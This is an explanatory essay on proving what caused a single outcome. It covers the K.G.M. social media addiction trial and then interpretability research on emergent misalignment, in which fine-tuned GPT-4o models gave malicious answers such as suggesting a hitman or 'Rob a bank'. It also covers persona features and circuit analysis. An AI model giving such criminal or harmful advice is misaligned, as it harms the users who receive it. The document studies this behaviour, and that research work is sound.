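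She was right to reject the companies' related argument that they could not be liable if the harm would never have occurred without other people's posts. An injury can have several necessary causes. For example, if a notification wakes a girl at two in the morning and she reads a cruel comment, she might have been fine without the comment, or if she had read it after breakfast.

### Ruling out the other causes

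Even perfect evidence about design would not show what made K.G.M. ill. In American injury cases, plaintiffs usually address such questions through a doctor who has carried out a differential etiology. The term is modelled on differential diagnosis, in which a doctor works out which disease a patient has. In a differential etiology, the doctor already knows the disease and looks for its cause. She lists every plausible cause and needs evidence of general causation for each. She then rules out those that do not fit the patient's history and test results. If the defendant's product remains, she judges whether it more likely than not caused the illness.

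In *Differential Etiology* (2021), Joseph Sanders, David Faigman, Peter Imrey and Philip Dawid argue that lawyers and courts too often treat this reasoning as logical deduction. They describe it as a statistical inference that also depends on a model of how the causes are related. Much of the evidence for it is the same group data that established general causation.

Deduction would work only if the list of possible causes were complete. When many cases have no known cause, the doctor cannot rule out an unknown one. Suppose an illness affects 12 in every 1,000 unexposed people, and an exposure adds 6 cases per 1,000, for a relative risk of 1.5. Assume that the exposure protects nobody, and that the 6 people it harms have none of the other known causes.

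| Of the 12 ordinary cases, how many have no known cause | Chance that the exposure caused a patient's illness, before checking for other causes | Chance after ruling out every other known cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 100% |
| 6 | 33% | 50% |
| 10 | 33% | 38% |
| 12 | 33% | 33% |

Ruling out other causes settles what caused an illness if doctors understand the illness completely, but adds nothing if they don't understand it at all, however carefully they go through the patient's records. Dr Palmer, an expert for the Bendectin plaintiffs, was near the bottom of this table because most birth defects have no known cause.

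Unexplained cases matter less when the exposure multiplies the risk many times. If it added 60 cases to the 12, the chance that it caused a patient's illness would be at least 83%, even if all 12 were unexplained. This helps explain *Wendell v. GlaxoSmithKline* (2017), in which the Ninth Circuit let doctors testify that drugs for bowel disease had caused a young man's lymphoma, although most cases of that lymphoma have no known cause. The disease is so rare that even a handful of cases among people who take the drugs is striking.

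The same court was stricter in *Engilis v. Monsanto* (2025). Peter Engilis blamed the weedkiller Roundup for his blood cancer, and his medical expert used differential etiology to support this claim. The court upheld the exclusion of the expert's testimony because he had not reliably ruled out obesity as a cause. It added that federal judges should not presume that expert evidence is admissible.

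It was fair to expect the expert to address obesity. But a man can be obese and also have been harmed by a weedkiller, so the expert would have done better to compare how much each raises the risk than to try to rule one out. If courts insist that experts rule out other causes, they will exclude careful experts who admit that several remain and encourage others to overstate what they have ruled out.

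### K.G.M.'s own history

K.G.M. testified that she spent all day on social media and that the emotional "rush" she got from likes and notifications kept her on her phone. Her testimony is good evidence of compulsive use, because she felt the pull of the notifications directly. It is weaker evidence that the apps caused her depression, because she could not observe how she would have felt as a teenager without them.

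The defence questioned whether "social media addiction" is a scientifically valid idea. It also suggested that her troubles came from verbal and physical abuse by her parents, according to FOX 11's *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial* (2026). If the abuse happened, it might have caused the depression by itself, in which case the scrolling was an unhappy child's escape. Or it might have made her more vulnerable to the apps. Mojtabai believes that young people with existing mental health problems are especially at risk from social media. If that was true of her, the abuse and the apps both contributed.

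Differential etiology cannot distinguish between these explanations, since both include an abused girl who used her phone too much. The order of events would help more. If her mood was poor before she opened an account, the apps did not start the problem, though they could have made it worse. If her mood improved during weeks without a phone and worsened again afterwards, that would resemble the case of the schoolteacher whose urges disappeared and returned with his tumour.

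People remember such details poorly, and the companies' login records could be a much better guide. Daily Journal's *Judge narrows expert testimony ahead of second social media bellwether trial* (2026) reports that Kuhl later admitted newly produced account data about another plaintiff, but barred part of Snap's analysis because it came too late. Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that in one of the later cases she also let the companies present evidence of other possible causes, such as a sexual assault.

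Kuhl thought a jury could decide the question despite the rival causes. She gave the example of a woman who unlawfully loses her job during a divorce and is then too depressed to leave the house for six months. Jurors regularly decide how much of such distress to blame on the employer, and in California they can do so without an expert. But they have no special method, so they have to rely, like the judges in Mrs Costello's case, on what they think usually happens to people.

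### What "substantial factor" means

Under Kuhl's ruling, a company is liable if its negligent design was a "substantial factor" in causing the plaintiff's injury. California's standard jury instruction defines this as something a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it does not have to be the only cause.

Proving this is usually not very different from proving that the harm would not have happened otherwise, though it sounds much easier. The standard instruction also says that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. Judges leave that sentence out when two independent causes were each sufficient to produce the harm. For example, if two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have burned down alone, each fire-setter can truthfully say that the house would have been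 lost anyway. The substantial-factor test lets a court hold both liable.

The distinction would decide K.G.M.'s case only if either the abuse or the apps alone would have made her just as ill. If the abuse would have left her mildly depressed and the apps made the depression severe, the apps caused the added severity under both tests. Depression, unlike a missing limb, comes in degrees, so an app can injure someone who would have been depressed without it. A count of excess cases leaves out those people, just as it leaves out people whose cancer came early. Relative risks of 1.35 or 1.4 therefore do not show that most depressed heavy users were unharmed.

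The substantial-factor test does not lower the standard of proof either. The jury still had to find it more likely than not that each app's design had contributed to her injury in more than a trivial way.

### The verdict and its aftermath

The jurors deliberated for nine days and at one point told Kuhl they were struggling to agree about one of the two companies. Their verdict on 25 March 2026 was not unanimous, which California allows in civil cases if nine of the twelve jurors agree. They awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and made Meta responsible for 70% and YouTube for 30%.

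The verdict is weak evidence about the science. It shows that at least nine jurors who had heard weeks of testimony thought these two products had probably harmed this woman. They did not have to decide how many other teenagers the apps harm, or by how much. The 70% is a judgment about responsibility, and no study could have measured Instagram's share of one woman's depression.

The jury also awarded half of the money because it found that the companies had acted with "malice, oppression or fraud", which is a separate question from causation. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) quotes one juror telling reporters, "We wanted them to feel it". Evidence that a company knew of a danger and hid it is a good reason to punish the company, but it does not show that the danger caused a particular injury.

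The companies asked Kuhl for a new trial, or for judgment notwithstanding the verdict, in which a judge overrides a jury because the evidence cannot support its decision. She refused both requests in June. CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case* quotes her finding of "substantial evidence that Plaintiff was harmed by the design features of Instagram", regardless of the content on the platform. "Substantial" here means enough for a reasonable jury to rely on, so the finding does not settle the scientific dispute.

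Meta and YouTube have appealed, according to 630 KHOW's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). Meta mainly argues that the lawsuit gets around Section 230 and the constitutional protection of free speech. If Meta wins on that ground, the court may not rule on what made K.G.M. ill.

No other individual plaintiff's bellwether case in Los Angeles has reached a verdict. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) reports that the plaintiff R.K.C. settled with Snap, TikTok and YouTube, then dropped her claims against Meta. Two more plaintiffs, S.J. and K.D.B., settled with all four companies, with Snap settling last, on 2 November 2026. People close to Meta said it settled for business reasons. A company may pay to avoid legal costs or to keep its executives off the witness stand, so the settlements are weak evidence of whether the apps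 harmed these teenagers.

Novak Jones (2026), in *Snap settles with two teens during trial testing claims social media caused*, reports that in August Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by nearly every American state and territory. Group evidence is the right kind for those claims because the governments had sued over harm to teenagers in general. The largest payments therefore do not depend on any one teenager's history. The next bellwether trials are due to begin in March 2027.

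## OpenAI's internal features as explanations of misaligned answers

A researcher can ask a language model the same question twice and change something inside the model before the second attempt, whereas nobody can rerun K.G.M.'s childhood without Instagram. Explaining one answer should therefore be easier than explaining one illness. In 2025 OpenAI researchers used such experiments to find out why a model trained on bad advice about cars also recommends robbing banks, and they found internal patterns that raise or lower the rate of malicious answers. This is good evidence about the model in general, but much weaker evidence about why it gave any particular answer.

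### What researchers can see and change inside a model

A language model splits the user's text, called the prompt, into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software then draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. The same prompt can therefore produce a helpful answer on one run and a harmful one on another.

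The model computes the probabilities by passing each token through a series of layers. Each layer represents the token as a list of numbers, called activations, which is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some directions in that space tend to correspond to a recognisable concept, such as sarcasm, and researchers call these directions features.

Researchers find features by training a separate network, a sparse autoencoder. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes one with two layers. The first turns the activations into a much longer list of feature values, and the second is trained to rebuild the activations from that list. The training favours having few features active at once. OpenAI's version has 2.1 million features, of which 64 are active on any one token. People or other models then name each feature based on the texts that activate it most, so the names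 are interpretations.

Finding that a feature is active is only an observation. To run an experiment, researchers can steer the model by adding the feature's direction to the activations or subtracting it. They can also ablate the feature by removing its contribution or replacing it with a baseline value. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents as interpretability researchers, shows why the experiment matters. When the agents had to find features for Portuguese, many of the features they submitted were strongly associated with Portuguese text, but only a few made the model write Portuguese when steered. The features that four of the agents chose did not do so on any of six prompts.

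### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning is extra training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The model then wrote insecure code, as they expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When a user wrote that they had had enough of their husband, for instance, it suggested hiring a hitman. On a set of selected questions, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

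The rate depends heavily on the questions. It was only 6% on the original study's broader set of 48 questions (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*).

Betley and colleagues found that models did not become misaligned when trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it, for instance for a security class. They concluded that the apparent intent behind the examples matters as well as their content. This may not hold for every model. A smaller model that Nadaf tested gave 1.8–5.2% misaligned answers after training on insecure code and 4.5–8.0% after training on the educational version.

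These rates already explain individual answers well in one respect, because they can show that the fine-tuning probably caused a given malicious answer. The original and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o differ only in the fine-tuning, so nothing confounds the comparison. Suppose testers drew 100 answers from the original model and found none malicious. Its true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Even then, with a rate of 20% after fine-tuning, the probability that the fine-tuning caused a given malicious answer would be at least 85%. The rates don't show what changed inside the model to produce such answers.

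### From 2.1 million features to ten

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), describes how the model trained on bad car advice, when asked for ten ways to make money fast, began its list with "Rob a bank".

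The researchers tested each model on 44 prompts that might elicit malicious answers. A second model graded the answers, and each tested model's misalignment score was the percentage of its answers graded malicious. The researchers then looked in two steps for the features responsible.

The first step was correlational. OpenAI's researchers averaged each feature's activity over the 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, ranked the features by how much this average had increased, and kept the top 1,000. Fine-tuning changes many things in a model, so a feature can become more active without having anything to do with malicious answers.

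The second step was an experiment in which OpenAI's researchers added each of the 1,000 features to the original GPT-4o at a fixed strength and graded its answers. They took the 40 features that produced the most misalignment, adjusted the strength of each so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and ended up with ten features. Subtracting these from the misaligned models made their answers less malicious.

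The two steps ranked the features very differently. Wang and colleagues number each feature by its place in the first ranking, and the final ten are numbers 10, 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573, so none of the nine features that increased most is among them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used a similar method on four openly available models and found no correlation between how much a feature had increased and how well it steered the model. They also found that steering with randomly chosen features almost never produced coherent malicious answers, so the effect does not come from disturbing the model in just any direction.

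Feature 10 had the strongest effect. It is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains, and on prompts that tell the model to play a character without rules. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a cartoon villain. Subtracting it almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but reduced it less in the model trained on bad legal advice.

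They also have a plausible explanation for why bad car advice would strengthen this feature. Fine-tuning adjusts a model to make the example answers more probable, and a character who means harm is more likely to give bad advice. When the researchers artificially strengthened the feature in the original GPT-4o, every set of incorrect advice became more probable, and almost every set of correct advice became less probable.

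### A feature of the model or a cause of the answer

The average activity of the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. But that comparison is between models, as Robinson's was between states, so it does not show that, within one model, the feature is more active when the answer is malicious.

Some of the paper's other results show that the toxic persona feature's activity does not always match malicious answers. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature became noticeably more active, but the misalignment score stayed at zero. The same happened in a model trained to cheat on programming tests. Some models trained on ordinary human writing gave misaligned answers although the feature was not very active. Wang and colleagues suspect a different cause in those models because they were often incoherent too. These results don't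 rule out the feature as a cause, but a malicious answer from a model in which it is active could still have come from something else.

Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of crime but not to more factual errors, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire produced factual errors. The toxic persona feature is therefore a more likely cause of advice to rob a bank than of a false claim about history.

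Subtracting a feature is also a poor test of whether its increase caused the problem, because researchers may push the feature well below its level in the original model. That could reduce misaligned answers even if the increase didn't cause them, just as aspirin can relieve a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. A better test would return the feature to its level before fine-tuning and change nothing else.

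OpenAI's December 2025 post *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* shows that a remedy can differ from a cause. Of the features that became less active after training on bad advice, the one that fell most seems to represent the model's usual role as a helpful assistant. Adding it back reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model. But subtracting features of this kind from the original model often did little to make it malicious. Malicious answers may therefore require both a stronger toxic persona and a weaker assistant persona, in which case restoring either to its original level could have prevented the same answer.

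### A score for one answer

In the same month, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, tried to select features more directly. They estimated how much each feature had contributed to an answer the model gave, instead of looking for features that had increased.

For a given prompt and answer C, let L be minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives C, so L rises as C becomes less probable. Let *a* be the model's activations at one token of the prompt, and *d* the direction of a feature. The dot product *a*·*d* measures how much of the feature is present at that token. Let *ā* be the average activations over a large range of prompts, so *ā*·*d* is the usual amount of the feature.

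Ideally, the researchers would ablate the feature by replacing *a*·*d* with *ā*·*d* and measure the change in L. If L rises, the feature had been making C more probable. But their autoencoder has about two million features, and each would need a separate run of the model, so they estimate the change from the slope of L.

The slope is the gradient *g*, which gives the rate at which L changes with each activation. One calculation yields *g* for all features at once. The product *g*·*d* is then the rate at which L changes as the amount of one feature grows. Ablation changes that amount by (*ā* − *a*)·*d*, so if the slope stays constant, L changes by

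(*g*·*d*)((*ā* − *a*)·*d*) = −(*g*·*d*)((*a* − *ā*)·*d*).

The right-hand side is the attribution score. Its first factor, −(*g*·*d*), measures how strongly a small increase in the feature would favour this answer. The second, (*a* − *ā*)·*d*, measures how much more active than usual the feature is on this prompt. The table uses invented figures to show how the two combine.

| Feature | Amount on this prompt | Usual amount | Change in L per extra unit | Score | Probability of the answer after ablation |
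|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active and favours the answer | 5 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 45% of what it was |
| Active but irrelevant | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Unchanged |
| Favours the answer but no more active than usual | 1 | 1 | −0.9 | 0 | Unchanged |
| Active and opposes the answer | 5 | 1 | +0.2 | −0.8 | 2.2 times what it was |

Dupre la Tour and Mossing prefer this score to the slope alone because of the case in the third row. The slope picks out features that could produce the answer, including ones that played no part in it.

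If the estimate is accurate, the score is the logarithm of a relative risk. In the first row, the answer was 2.2 times as likely with the feature at its actual level as it would have been at its usual level. The Ninth Circuit's threshold of two corresponds to a score of about 0.69. Above that, the feature more likely than not made the difference in whether the model gave this answer.

There are two reasons not to apply this directly to a real answer. First, the slope may not stay constant. If a feature has already made an answer almost certain, a little more or less of it makes little difference, so the score is close to zero even though removing the feature entirely might change the answer. Second, the amount *a*·*d* includes contributions from other features that point in similar directions, so one feature can score highly because of another.

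The more serious problem is that L concerns the exact wording of C. Without the feature, "Rob a bank" might become half as probable while "Rob a jeweller" becomes more probable. The feature would then have caused this answer, in the sense that the model would probably have written something else without it, but the user would still have received criminal advice.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing partly deal with this by taking a second, acceptable answer to the same prompt and subtracting its score from the bad answer's score. A feature that makes both texts equally more probable then scores zero, and a high score means that the feature favours the bad text over the acceptable one. The comparison still covers only one of the countless other answers, good and bad, that the model might have given.

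The score cannot explain why one run produced the malicious answer and another produced the acceptable one. The researchers average it over the tokens of the prompt, which both answers share and which the model processes before writing either. The feature is therefore equally active on the prompt in both cases, so the factor (*a* − *ā*)·*d* is identical and only the slopes differ. That activity may explain why a malicious answer was likely, but whether a particular run produced one depended on the random draw of tokens. Waldroup's gene variant has the same limitation, because he also carried it on the nights when he attacked nobody.

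### The "provocative" feature

Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied the score to two models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned. The other sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. They collected 35 pairs of answers from the first model and 148 from the second, using prompts that had produced both good and bad answers. For each model, they averaged the scores over the pairs and steered with the 100 highest-scoring features. They compared these with the 100 features whose activity had increased most. More of the high-scoring features changed the models' behaviour, and their average effect was larger, so the score is a better way to choose features for testing.

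The same feature ranked first in both studies. It is most active on heated political argument, and GPT-5 described the answers it produces under steering as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary", so the researchers called it the provocative feature. It also had the strongest effect when they added it to well-behaved models, increasing misalignment by 53% in the first study and undesirable validation by 40% in the second.

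These percentages appear to be percentage-point changes in the share of answers that a grader marked as bad. The researchers describe the model they steered in the first study as having no misaligned behaviour, so a relative increase of 53% would barely change that share.

Both figures come from strongly steering a model other than the misaligned ones, so neither is the share of the misaligned models' bad answers that the feature caused. Steering can also push a feature beyond any level it reaches naturally. In one of the models that Vetter and colleagues studied, steering with a single feature made 62% of answers misaligned, while fine-tuning on bad advice never made more than 35% misaligned. They also found that the features best at making a well-behaved model malicious were not always good at correcting a misaligned one. In two of their four models, the top feature did not consistently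 correct the misalignment. A feature that can cause malicious answers is therefore not necessarily what causes them in a given model.

Averaging can also give a high rank to a feature that had no part in most of the answers. Suppose one feature scores 3 on 12 of the 35 pairs and 0 on the other 23, while a second scores 1 on every pair. The first has the higher average, 1.03 against 1. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average to reduce noise from particular prompts and tokens, which makes sense for finding features that matter in general. The follow-up test serves the same purpose, because steering produces new answers and the grader counts how many are bad. It does not check the explanation of any of the original 35 answers.

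### What caused the advice to rob a bank?

The fine-tuning very probably caused the answer. The original GPT-4o never gave a malicious answer to Betley and colleagues' test question about making money quickly. Wang and colleagues also give good reason to believe that the fine-tuning made the toxic persona feature more active and that this feature can produce criminal advice, which is a claim about general causation.

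To establish specific causation, we would need to know whether the answer would have been harmless if the toxic persona feature had stayed at its level before fine-tuning. The published results do not include that test for this answer. A researcher could run the same prompt many times, first with the model as it is and then with the feature set back to that level. Suppose 40 of 100 answers were malicious in the first condition and 10 of 100 in the second. By the arithmetic used for Ann's drug, the probability that the increase in the feature caused a given malicious answer to this prompt would be at least 75%.

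That would be far better evidence than an average over 44 prompts, since steering that works on average can have the opposite effect on individual prompts. But like a single-person drug trial, it would still give only a rate. To go beyond a rate, researchers have to examine a single run and test what happens when they alter it.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that researchers who study misalignment often read too much into a model's behaviour because they have done too few causal tests. OpenAI's researchers ran many causal tests, but these measured how often a model misbehaves, so they are weaker evidence about any one answer.

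### Tracing the features to training data

The sparse autoencoder that revealed the toxic persona feature was trained on the model as it was before any chat training. OpenAI states that the model learned the pattern from data that describes bad behaviour. The main evidence is that such texts activate the feature now. That is suggestive, but the model could have learned the feature from other texts and the feature would still respond to these.

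Vetter and colleagues studied this more systematically in August 2026. The developers of the four models they examined had not published the training data, so the researchers used a million web pages from an open collection instead. For each of 23 features that could make a model malicious, they ranked the pages by how strongly each one activated the feature. Pages about fictional villains, manipulation and domination repeatedly ranked high. Features for sarcasm responded to a mocking tone on many subjects.

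They then fine-tuned models on some of these pages to see whether the text would make a model malicious. Human-written pages, tidied up and paired with suitable prompts, did not. Fewer than 5% of answers were misaligned in any version, and many versions were largely incoherent. In a separate check with the raw pages, 21 of the 23 features became more active, so the pages did move the models in the expected direction. But training on new questions and answers that another model wrote from the same pages led to as many as 10.8% misaligned answers, with little incoherence. In the largest of the models, Gemma 3, the highest rate was 10.4%, compared with 4.0% under the same settings when the questions and answers were based on random pages. Both the subject matter and the form therefore contribute, but the researchers could not tell whether the form mattered because of the question-and-answer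 format or the machine-written style.

Vetter and colleagues describe the link between web pages and features as correlational. Testing whether it is causal would mean training a model from scratch without the suspect pages, which they could not afford. This kind of test is cheaper for later stages of training. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* concerns a model that had started to comply with harmful requests it used to refuse. The researchers identified training examples that seemed to cause the change, removed them and retrained the model, which then complied with such requests much less often.

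Nadaf intervened on the features instead of the data, blocking a small set of persona directions throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions changed nothing. This is strong evidence that the directions matter. But the intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, which may be the only reason the broader misalignment didn't appear. Nadaf also found the directions in a model that had already been through chat training, so their origin is unclear.

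Research of this kind can explain a model's disposition, such as why fine-tuning on bad advice can make it malicious. A researcher who wanted to explain the bank-robbery answer by a villain's speech on some fan page would have to show that the feature would have been weaker without that page, and that this answer would have been harmless with the weaker feature. Vetter and colleagues tested neither. A single page among billions probably makes almost no difference to the feature, so even a complete account of the feature's origin would only relate kinds of text to rates of answers.

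## Circuits and steering vectors: average results checked on single prompts

OpenAI's researchers wanted to know which features make malicious answers more likely. Other researchers study how a model works out an answer by looking for a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that carries out a task. They usually choose the circuit by averaging over hundreds of prompts, then judge it by another average. Steering vectors, a popular tool for changing a model's behaviour, also come from averages.

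Researchers can rerun any prompt with part of the model changed, so they can compare these averages with the individual cases behind them. Researchers who made this comparison found many prompts that the average describes poorly.

### How researchers find a circuit

Each component of a model passes its output along connections to later components. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) reports 32,491 connections in the small model GPT-2 and about a million in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Researchers therefore try to find the few that matter for a given task.

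In one standard task, the model should complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers pair each sentence with an altered one in which a third name replaces the second "John", so that nothing favours Mary over John. A connection's score on a prompt is how much the model's preference for Mary would change if that connection carried its value from the altered sentence. Each connection needs a separate run to test, so with larger models researchers estimate the scores from slopes, as OpenAI's researchers did for features.

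They repeat this for hundreds of prompts, average each connection's scores, and keep the connections with the highest averages, for example the top 5%. To test the resulting circuit, they run new prompts with every other connection carrying its value from the altered sentence. Faithfulness is the share of the model's behaviour that the circuit reproduces:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)).

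Here m measures the preference for the right answer as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the model's probability for "Mary" and its probability for "John". G is the full model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the model with every connection carrying its altered value.

Suppose the full model makes Mary 20 times as probable as John, so m(G) is about 3, and altering every connection makes the two names equally probable, so m(∅) is 0. If the circuit makes Mary 11 times as probable as John, m(C) is about 2.4 and faithfulness is 0.8. The score exceeds 1 if the circuit favours Mary more strongly than the full model does, and it is negative if m(C) is below m(∅).

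A high score shows that the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, but not that the circuit is necessary, since another part of the model might also be enough. Rai and colleagues cite a study that found several circuits for the same task with few connections in common. These circuits resemble the two fires that could each have burned down the house.

### Two mechanisms in one circuit

Rai and colleagues tested what happens when the prompts do not all work the same way. They used simple sums, such as "10 + 50 =", and entity binding, a task in which the model reads which object is in which box and then says what one box contains. They looked for a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using sums alone, box prompts alone, and an equal mixture of the two.

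| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on sums | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half and half | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit for each task is nearly useless on the other, so the model seems to handle sums and boxes differently. The circuit from the mixture does well on both, but its connections suggest that it combines separate mechanisms. Of these connections, 15% are shared with only the sums circuit, 55% with only the boxes circuit, 28% with both, and 2% with neither. A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit's two scores might conclude that the model has a single mechanism for both tasks.

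Averaging explains how this can happen. Suppose one connection scores 10 on sums and 0 on boxes, a second scores 0 on sums and 10 on boxes, and a third scores 4 on both. Their averages over an equal mix of the two tasks are 5, 5 and 4. If the circuit includes only the two connections with the highest averages, it omits the only one that both tasks share. Faithfulness can stay high because the circuit still contains the connection each task depends on most.

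Averaging can also remove a rare mechanism from the circuit. If a connection scores 10 on 3% of the prompts and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.3, and researchers will probably leave it out. Suppose the resulting circuit reproduces none of the model's behaviour on those prompts and 92% of it on the others. If the model's preference is equally strong on all prompts, overall faithfulness is still 0.89. Anyone trying to explain the model's output on one of the rare prompts would have the wrong circuit and could not tell this from the overall score.

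The mixing result held for all ten combinations of model and task pair that Rai and colleagues tried with their main scoring method, and for seven of nine with a cruder estimate of the scores. With the cruder estimate, the mixture of sums and boxes gave a circuit that scored 0.71 on sums and only 0.08 on boxes, so the average mostly picked out sums. A third method, which disables connections one at a time instead of estimating their effects, agreed with the main result in the single case they tested. Rai and colleagues conclude only that faithfulness can fail to reveal a mixture.

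### The same task in different words

Researchers studying arithmetic are unlikely to include questions about boxes by accident, so it would matter more if prompts that people regard as one task also relied on different mechanisms. To test this, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks. For example, they added a third person to the sentence about Mary and John, or asked about the eighth box in a list instead of the first. In three models, they found a circuit for each variant and tried it on other variants of the same task. A circuit failed if it scored lower than the other variant's own circuit by more than they would expect from the random choice of test prompts.

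In 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did.

Those 7 pairs, only 5% of the total, are the best evidence of separate mechanisms. The 86 are harder to interpret because a circuit for a difficult variant may contain everything an easy one needs. In Llama, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but a circuit for adding two did not work for three. Rewording made no difference in a pattern-completion task, where circuits transferred in both directions for all nine pairs of variants.

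A published circuit can fail on a new prompt because the mechanism is different or because the circuit is incomplete. The difference matters less to someone who wants to apply the circuit, since the explanation fails either way. In 93 of the 136 pairs, it failed in at least one direction. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit for questions about the first box in a list of eight scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the last box. Performance declined with distance along the list, so it is hard to say where one mechanism would end and another begin.

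Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, also found that wording changes the circuit. They gave GPT-2 a task in which it has to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, and identified a circuit separately for each of 1,000 sentences. The sentence patterns fell into two groups. Circuits shared many connections within a group but almost none across groups.

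They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase a task in endless ways. That does not follow, since these phrasings might share a few circuits, as the two groups in their results suggest. The practical difficulty is that researchers cannot reliably predict which circuit a model will use for a new phrasing.

In one example from Wu and colleagues, a circuit from one sentence favoured the wrong verb forms in another. After "The teachers the parent", the verb should agree with "parent", as in "the teachers the parent knows". The full model gives correct verb forms 12 percentage points more probability than incorrect ones. When Wu and colleagues kept only the circuit from "The senators like to watch television shows and", the incorrect forms got 22 points more than the correct ones.

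This example does not establish Wu and colleagues' interpretation that the circuit pushes the model in the wrong direction. Every connection outside the circuit carried its value from the altered sentence, "The teachers the parents", after which a plural verb is correct, so the model would probably have favoured the plural even if the circuit did nothing. They compare the result with the model's score on the original sentence, but they need to compare it with the score on the altered one.

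They also tested models trained with most of their parameters set to zero, hoping these would use a single compact circuit for all phrasings of a task. The models still used different circuits for different phrasings. As the number of nonzero parameters fell, circuits for different phrasings overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks. The greater overlap may only mean that the models were reusing the same few parts for everything.

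### Grouping the prompts first

Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before averaging their scores. For each prompt, they list just enough of the highest-scoring connections to make up 99% of the total score. They then cluster prompts with similar lists and use the usual method to find one circuit for each group.

This changes the reference class that a researcher averages over, from prompts that people regard as the same task to prompts that the model seems to process in the same way. Wu and colleagues similarly suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit.

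The sorting works well when the differences are large. In a GPT-2 experiment that combined sentences about names with repeated patterns, the program sorted the prompts into seven groups without task labels, and each group contained prompts from only one task.

Results are weaker within a single task. The program largely separated the two variants in each of the 7 pairs where neither variant's circuit had worked on the other variant. In four of those pairs, the resulting circuits clearly specialised in different variants, compared with two when Rai and colleagues split the prompts at random. For the other pairs, grouping was not consistently better than a random split. In these tests they also gave the program the number of groups, which a researcher with an unfamiliar set of prompts would not know.

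Explaining one answer would also require deciding which group its prompt belongs to, a problem Rai and colleagues leave for future work.

### Extreme scores on single prompts

A circuit with high average faithfulness can still score far from the ideal value of 1 on a single prompt. For one sentence, Wu and colleagues found that the faithfulness of a circuit with only 31 connections differed from 1 by 0.27, while some larger circuits were off by about 80. They had found the circuits using that sentence alone, so other prompts did not cause these errors.

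They argue that such scores mostly come from the definition of faithfulness, which divides the circuit's effect by the full model's effect. This denominator is close to zero when switching from the altered prompt to the real one barely changes the full model's preference. The invented figures below illustrate this.

| Prompt | Full model's effect, m(G) − m(∅) | Circuit's effect, m(C) − m(∅) | Error | Faithfulness |
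|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large effect | 4.00 | 3.60 | −0.40 | 0.90 |
| Tiny effect | 0.05 | 0.45 | +0.40 | 9.00 |
| Both effects added together | 4.05 | 4.05 | 0 | 1.00 |

The circuit is off by the same amount on both prompts, but one score looks good and the other looks very bad. In GPT-2, Wu and colleagues found that the sentences with the worst scores tended to have the smallest effects. The error before dividing by the effect tended to be larger on sentences with larger effects. This is good evidence that the extreme scores do not identify the worst circuits.

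Rai and colleagues had the same problem when they gave Qwen boxes with colours instead of letters. The full model scored almost the same as the model with every connection altered, so chance in the selection of test prompts could move faithfulness by about 122 percentage points. They therefore left that comparison out.

Wu and colleagues recommend adding up the effects over all prompts before dividing. The researchers in the statin trial did much the same when some participants had almost no increase in symptoms to divide by. In the table, averaging the two faithfulness scores gives 4.95, while adding the effects first gives 1.00. The second figure is also misleading, because 1.00 is a perfect score and the circuit is wrong on both prompts. Its errors are in opposite directions, so they cancel, just as a drug's harms and benefits can cancel in a trial.

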